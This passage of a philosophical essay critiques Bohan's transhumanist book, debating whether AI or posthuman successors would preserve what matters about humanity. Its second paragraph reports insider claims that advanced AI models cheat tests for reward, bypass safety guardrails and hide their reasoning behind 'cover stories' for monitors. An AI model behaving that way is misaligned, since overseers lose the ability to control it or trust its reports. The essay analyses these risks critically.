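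AI has advanced much faster. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. The models do not yet far surpass humans in virtually every field. Still, if more-than-human intelligence arrives within the next decade or two, it will almost certainly be AI, so Bohan's case for enhancement has become, in practice, mostly a case for AI.

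Mills also gives reasons to doubt that such a system would be a safe custodian. More than two dozen sources told her about debates inside the two companies, where many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. They said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers train the models partly by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at cheating for the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Some hide their reasoning or give monitors a "cover story". Most of this comes from unnamed insiders, who disagree about the remedy. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. Still, these accounts give little support to Bohan's hope that greater intelligence will come with less self-interest.

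In the introduction to *Future Superhuman*, Bohan sets aside superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) as an "event horizon" subject, a reference to the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot see. She similarly told Booktopia that human frameworks break down when we try to imagine a superhuman state. This admission is reasonable, but it weakens the fourth premise, because if we can't foresee what a superintelligence would do, we can't be confident that it would keep us safe.

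The question soon became personal for Bohan, who opens her 2023 essay with the fear that AI had left her less than ten years to live. Griffith Review's summary of the essay describes AI as an all-knowing, ever-present force, and says that the story of the transhuman era lends itself to tales of destruction or of "salvation" through digital immortality. In that story, AI could lead to either of Bohan's two outcomes, transcendence or extinction. The essay is her latest known statement on the subject, so it is unclear whether she would still recommend the same path.

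Since then, some of the technologists whose understanding she trusted have begun to ask for restraint. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's alignment lead warned that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". However, several employees at leading AI companies think their executives no longer grasp how serious the risks are, which complicates Bohan's preference for technologists over politicians. One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and offer outsiders limited access through products, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

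Restraint would also matter to anyone who wants humans to become wiser before they hand over control. Biological enhancement, the slowest way of adding intelligence, would take decades, and people probably won't have that long unless they slow AI down. Enhancing humans in time therefore depends on the collective restraint that Bohan doubts unenhanced humans can manage.

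## Whether a posthuman future would count as human survival

A more intelligent custodian could end the danger without saving any humans, and Bohan seems prepared to accept that. In June 2022 she told *The Guardian* that in her best case for 2100, "humans are done. But humanity is not done". She seems to mean that the biological species could end while the qualities she values in it continued in other beings. Her fifth premise, that what follows us would keep what matters about us, depends on this distinction.

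### What Bohan wants to keep

The list Bohan gave Booktopia consists of sentience, intelligence, exploration, curiosity and innovation. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is what makes a life matter to whoever is living it. The other four are closer to the qualities valued in research. The list omits love, humour, loyalty and justice, but Bohan may not have meant it to be complete, since she also hoped that technology would relieve suffering and extend empathy. Still, when the interviewer asked what excited her most about a superhuman future, she answered, "The proliferation of higher forms of intelligence."

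Toby Ord also values humanity's qualities above its biology. In passages of *The Precipice* quoted by The American Scholar, he writes that he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish". He thinks reaching our full potential would probably involve changing into something beyond today's humanity. His standard is harder for a successor to meet than Bohan's list, because flourishing covers much more than curiosity and innovation.

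If intelligent aliens with feelings landed on Earth, it would be wrong to kill them, so a life can have great value without being human. But we can value something without accepting it as a replacement, as when parents believe that a stranger's child matters as much as their own and still refuse to swap.

Bohan regards death as the loss of everything of value. For the person who dies, every project and pleasure ends at once. Early in the book, she writes that we could conquer "aging, disease and involuntary death". According to Mudford, she also expects people to make better decisions if they lived much longer, because they would take distant dangers more seriously if they might live to suffer them.

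Bohan's view of death is hard to reconcile with her best case. If each death destroys everything of value to someone, the deaths of eight billion people would be an immense loss, however curious their successors were. The two views are easily compatible only if most of the humans who are "done" by 2100 have become something else instead of dying.

### Four ways for humans to be "done"

Bohan's wording leaves open whether posthumans would be us or somebody new. In a passage on the post-biological future that Mudford quotes, she describes a world in which "our minds and our bodies are digital", as if we would still be there. But when she calls for minds less tribal than ours, she says that we must "invent them", which suggests new beings. At least four different futures could fit her description.

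In the most attractive scenario, living people change gradually and by choice. A woman might take a drug at fifty that slows her ageing, add a memory implant at seventy and replace failing parts of her brain over the following century. At every stage she remembers her earlier life and wants the next change, so she has survived, even if biologists would no longer classify her as human.

Or people might stay roughly as they are while their descendants gradually become something else. Parents in each generation could edit their embryos a little until, eventually, nobody was human any more. This would be succession, and it has happened before. The fish that Bohan counts among our ancestors did not all have to die in a catastrophe for us to exist. Palaeontologists use the term "pseudoextinction" for a species that disappears by turning into another one. Everyone alive today would still die, but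 in the ordinary way, and they would leave descendants.

A third possibility is that humans die out and AI replaces them, as in Moravec's vision of "mind children". The species would be extinct, though the AIs might count as its heirs. This could happen without anyone being killed, if people stopped having children. If the last baby were born in 2100, the last human would probably die before 2225. Bohan's twelfth chapter is titled "The end of having babies", and her publisher's description mentions a "global baby-bust" alongside the spread of digital minds.

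Humans and posthumans might also coexist. The human species would clearly survive, but it could end up in a poor position. Mudford asks whether handing control to a superior AI-based species would have "really saved humanity", since the AIs would be overlords and humans an evolutionary backwater. If humans lived comfortably under the AIs, the outcome might count as an existential catastrophe, but only on Sandberg's broader definition.

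Bohan's choice between transcendence and extinction is clear for three of these futures. If AI replaces us, whether that counts as transcendence or extinction depends on what "extinction" means. If it means that no humans are left, this version of her best case is the extinction she warns against. If it means that nothing with her five qualities is left, the same world counts as transcendence. But then she can't recommend it by appealing to the ordinary horror of extinction, which is largely about people dying and leaving nobody behind.

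### A world of curious machines

In one hypothetical future, Earth in 2300 has no people on it. Conscious machines run the observatories, argue about mathematics and send probes to other stars, and they enjoy what they do. This future contains everything on Bohan's list.

Suppose that in one future people freely stop having children, and the last of them die of old age in the care of machines they love, while in another the machines kill everyone. Both futures score the same on the list, but almost anyone would see an enormous difference between them. Bohan presumably would too, since unaligned AI is one of the dangers she wants to escape. She therefore needs a further condition about how the successors treated the people they replaced. Without one, an AI that wiped us out could count as a success for her argument, provided it was conscious and curious.

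The machines might also have no feelings. They could still run observatories and write papers, but nothing would matter to them. By Bohan's standard this would be a failure, because her list includes sentience. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so the people handing over the planet could not be sure whether their successors would be conscious. They would also have no chance to correct a mistake. This is a strong reason to prefer a future in which humans are still around.

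Finally, suppose that machines with all five qualities came from another planet and settled here after a pandemic had killed everyone. Few people would say that humanity had survived. Bohan's phrase "earth-originating-intelligent-life" would exclude these machines, but coming from the same planet is a weak connection to humanity, since intelligent descendants of octopuses would also fit the phrase.

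What a successor inherits from humanity seems to matter more than how it originated. Machines that had learned from us and kept up our music, jokes and arguments could fairly be called humanity's heirs. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so something built on them might inherit much of our culture. But heirs normally inherit after a death, so calling machines our heirs would not show that humanity had survived.

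### Uploading and replacement

In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) attacks the idea of giving up biology altogether. Torres criticizes figures in Silicon Valley rather than Bohan, but the criticism applies to parts of her position. Torres distinguishes between a plan in which people become digital by uploading their minds to computers and one in which companies build autonomous AIs that are entirely separate from us and eventually take our place.

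Torres objects that an uploaded mind might not be you, even if it were conscious. As with any program, there could be two copies of it. If both copies were you, you could be in France and China at the same time, or both alive and dead if one copy stopped running. Torres concludes that a mind could perhaps be copied but a self could not, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's description of uploading as a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

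The argument shows that two separate copies can't both be strictly the same person as the original. It has less force against people who think, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did, that strict identity is not what matters in survival. For them, it could be enough that someone continues your memories, character and plans. The argument also doesn't count much against the woman who changes her brain piece by piece, at least until her mind becomes software that somebody could copy. If Bohan wants the digital future to be ours, gradual change is safer than scanning a brain and destroying it.

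Some transhumanists have doubts about digital life too. Torres reports that when a *New York Times* columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. He wanted people to transform their hearts, minds and bodies, but he did not want to become a program: "I'd rather have my body."

The plan to build separate successors is harder to describe as survival. Torres cites the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people working in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". Bohan appears to want successors because she loves certain things about humanity and fears losing them, whereas the people Lanier describes seem to regard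 our disappearance as an improvement. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026) similarly objects to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism. Bohan's motive would not help anyone, however, if humanity still disappeared.

Steve Fuller takes the other side in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*. He uses "cishuman", modelled on "cisgender", for the idea that one has to be born *Homo sapiens* to count as human. He applies the word to the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, who stresses biomedical enhancement and tends to dismiss the aspirations of AI. Fuller thinks this is likely to put Sorgner on the wrong side of history, because science and technology have already changed our sense of who we are. He may be right about where history is going, but that doesn't settle whether we should be glad of it, and a victory for AI would not make the AI human.

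### Harrington's case

Mary Harrington was more concerned with what happens to people on the way to a posthuman future. She opened her January 2023 debate with Bohan by joking that Bohan's side had already won. She dates the transhumanist era to the contraceptive Pill, legalized in America in 1960 and in Britain in 1961. In her account, medicine until then had tried to repair what was wrong with the body, whereas the Pill interrupted something normal for the sake of individual freedom. By that standard, she said, nearly every adult woman in the developed world is a transhumanist.

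Harrington thinks technology produced a "sexual marketplace" rather than liberating human sexuality, as the feminist Shulamith Firestone had imagined it would. Social and legal norms used to manage fertility, and when technology made them less necessary, a market replaced them. People at the top can do well in such a market, while poor or trafficked women are far more likely to become commodities.

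Harrington expects the same of any other bodily limit that biotechnology removes. She predicts that a cure for ageing would be prohibitively expensive and would mainly help the rich consolidate their wealth and power. It might also require tissue from other people. People already sell eggs, sperm and surrogate pregnancy, and the sellers are not usually rich or well connected.

The Pill is an odd basis for her prediction about price, because it became cheap, and Britain's National Health Service supplies it free. It better supports the claim that a widely available technology can still change life for people who never use it. Harrington also focuses mainly on the Pill's harms. Many women would say that it made an education or a career possible for them, even if it also made the dating market worse.

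Unequal access would weaken Bohan's case even if the technology worked perfectly. If only a few million people could afford to become superhuman, they would be a powerful minority living alongside everyone else, and humanity as a whole would not have transcended itself. Her hope that long lives will encourage long-term thinking would also apply only to people who could afford to live longer.

Harrington's most serious charge is that "You can't have transhumanism without throwing out humanism." She argues that if people are just "ape-brained meatsacks", as Bohan calls them, there is no reason to object to a market in organs, to infanticide or to engineering the masses to be more docile. She thinks these things are repellent only if humans have a special standing, and that Bohan is attacking that standing in the name of humanist values such as freedom and kindness.

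Bohan does not simply despise people, though her language invites the criticism. In her preface she says that human beauty and human flaws coexist. Doctors can believe that the body is badly designed in places without thinking that patients are worthless. According to an article by the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher David Roden thinks transhumanism falls largely within humanism, since transhumanists want more of the rationality, intelligence and autonomy that humanists prize.

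This is a reasonable reply about the history of ideas, but it doesn't answer Harrington's worry about protection. Humanism protects people partly by giving equal standing to those who reason badly or depend on others. Sentience, the first item on Bohan's list, could support a similar rule, because an infant can suffer as much as a professor. Tying standing to intelligence would instead put people with severe cognitive disabilities at risk immediately, and everyone else at risk once superhumans arrived.

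The list may also depend on who writes it. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology criticises transhumanist visions of a posthuman future as narrow, because they define intelligence and biology around particular "civilisational, racialised" forms of life and thought. Bohan's choice of exploration and innovation is open to a milder version of this complaint, because a monk, a grandmother or a subsistence farmer might have started with devotion, family or belonging to a place.

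### Who could agree to it

Sarah Wilson, an Australian writer who interviewed Bohan for her podcast, asked why nobody had consulted the public before "the train took off". Consent is simplest when people change themselves. In February 2023, Bohan, Fuller and Sandberg discussed "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone, before a London audience in the FUTURES Podcast's *Our Superhuman Future*. This right would offer less protection if employers came to expect a memory implant, because people could legally refuse one but would hurt their job prospects by doing so.

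Parents already make irreversible choices for children who can't be asked, so editing embryos is not a completely new kind of decision. Editing is more worrying when the change is hard to undo and every later generation inherits it. No one has comparable authority to approve replacing humanity. Couples may choose not to have children, but that doesn't mean they agree to the end of the species. A majority could not vote away the lives of a minority, and the guests at a symposium on worthy successors have even less authority than a majority.

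Bohan told Wilson she worried about the opposite mistake, that frightened people in a time of transition would put themselves first and deny trillions of future people a good life. Her argument is strong if those people will exist anyway and would inherit a ruined world, but weaker if they would exist only because of the transition, since people who never exist do not miss anything. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create happy people is a loss, so it would be rash to risk the species on one answer.

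Bohan has a better reply, which is that no available course has everyone's consent. Carrying on as we are also exposes everyone to danger they haven't agreed to, including people who would accept enhancement to escape it. If every major change needed unanimous agreement, so would the decision to keep nuclear weapons or build stronger AI.

One could still prefer courses that leave objectors alive and free and that later generations can reverse. Voluntary enhancement and coexistence could meet those conditions, but replacement could not. Mudford doubts that people would willingly hand control to enhanced humans or machines, and says of himself, "Not me, I can tell you." Those who felt the same could demand guarantees before the transition began, but afterwards they would be too weak to enforce them and would have to rely on their successors to honour them.
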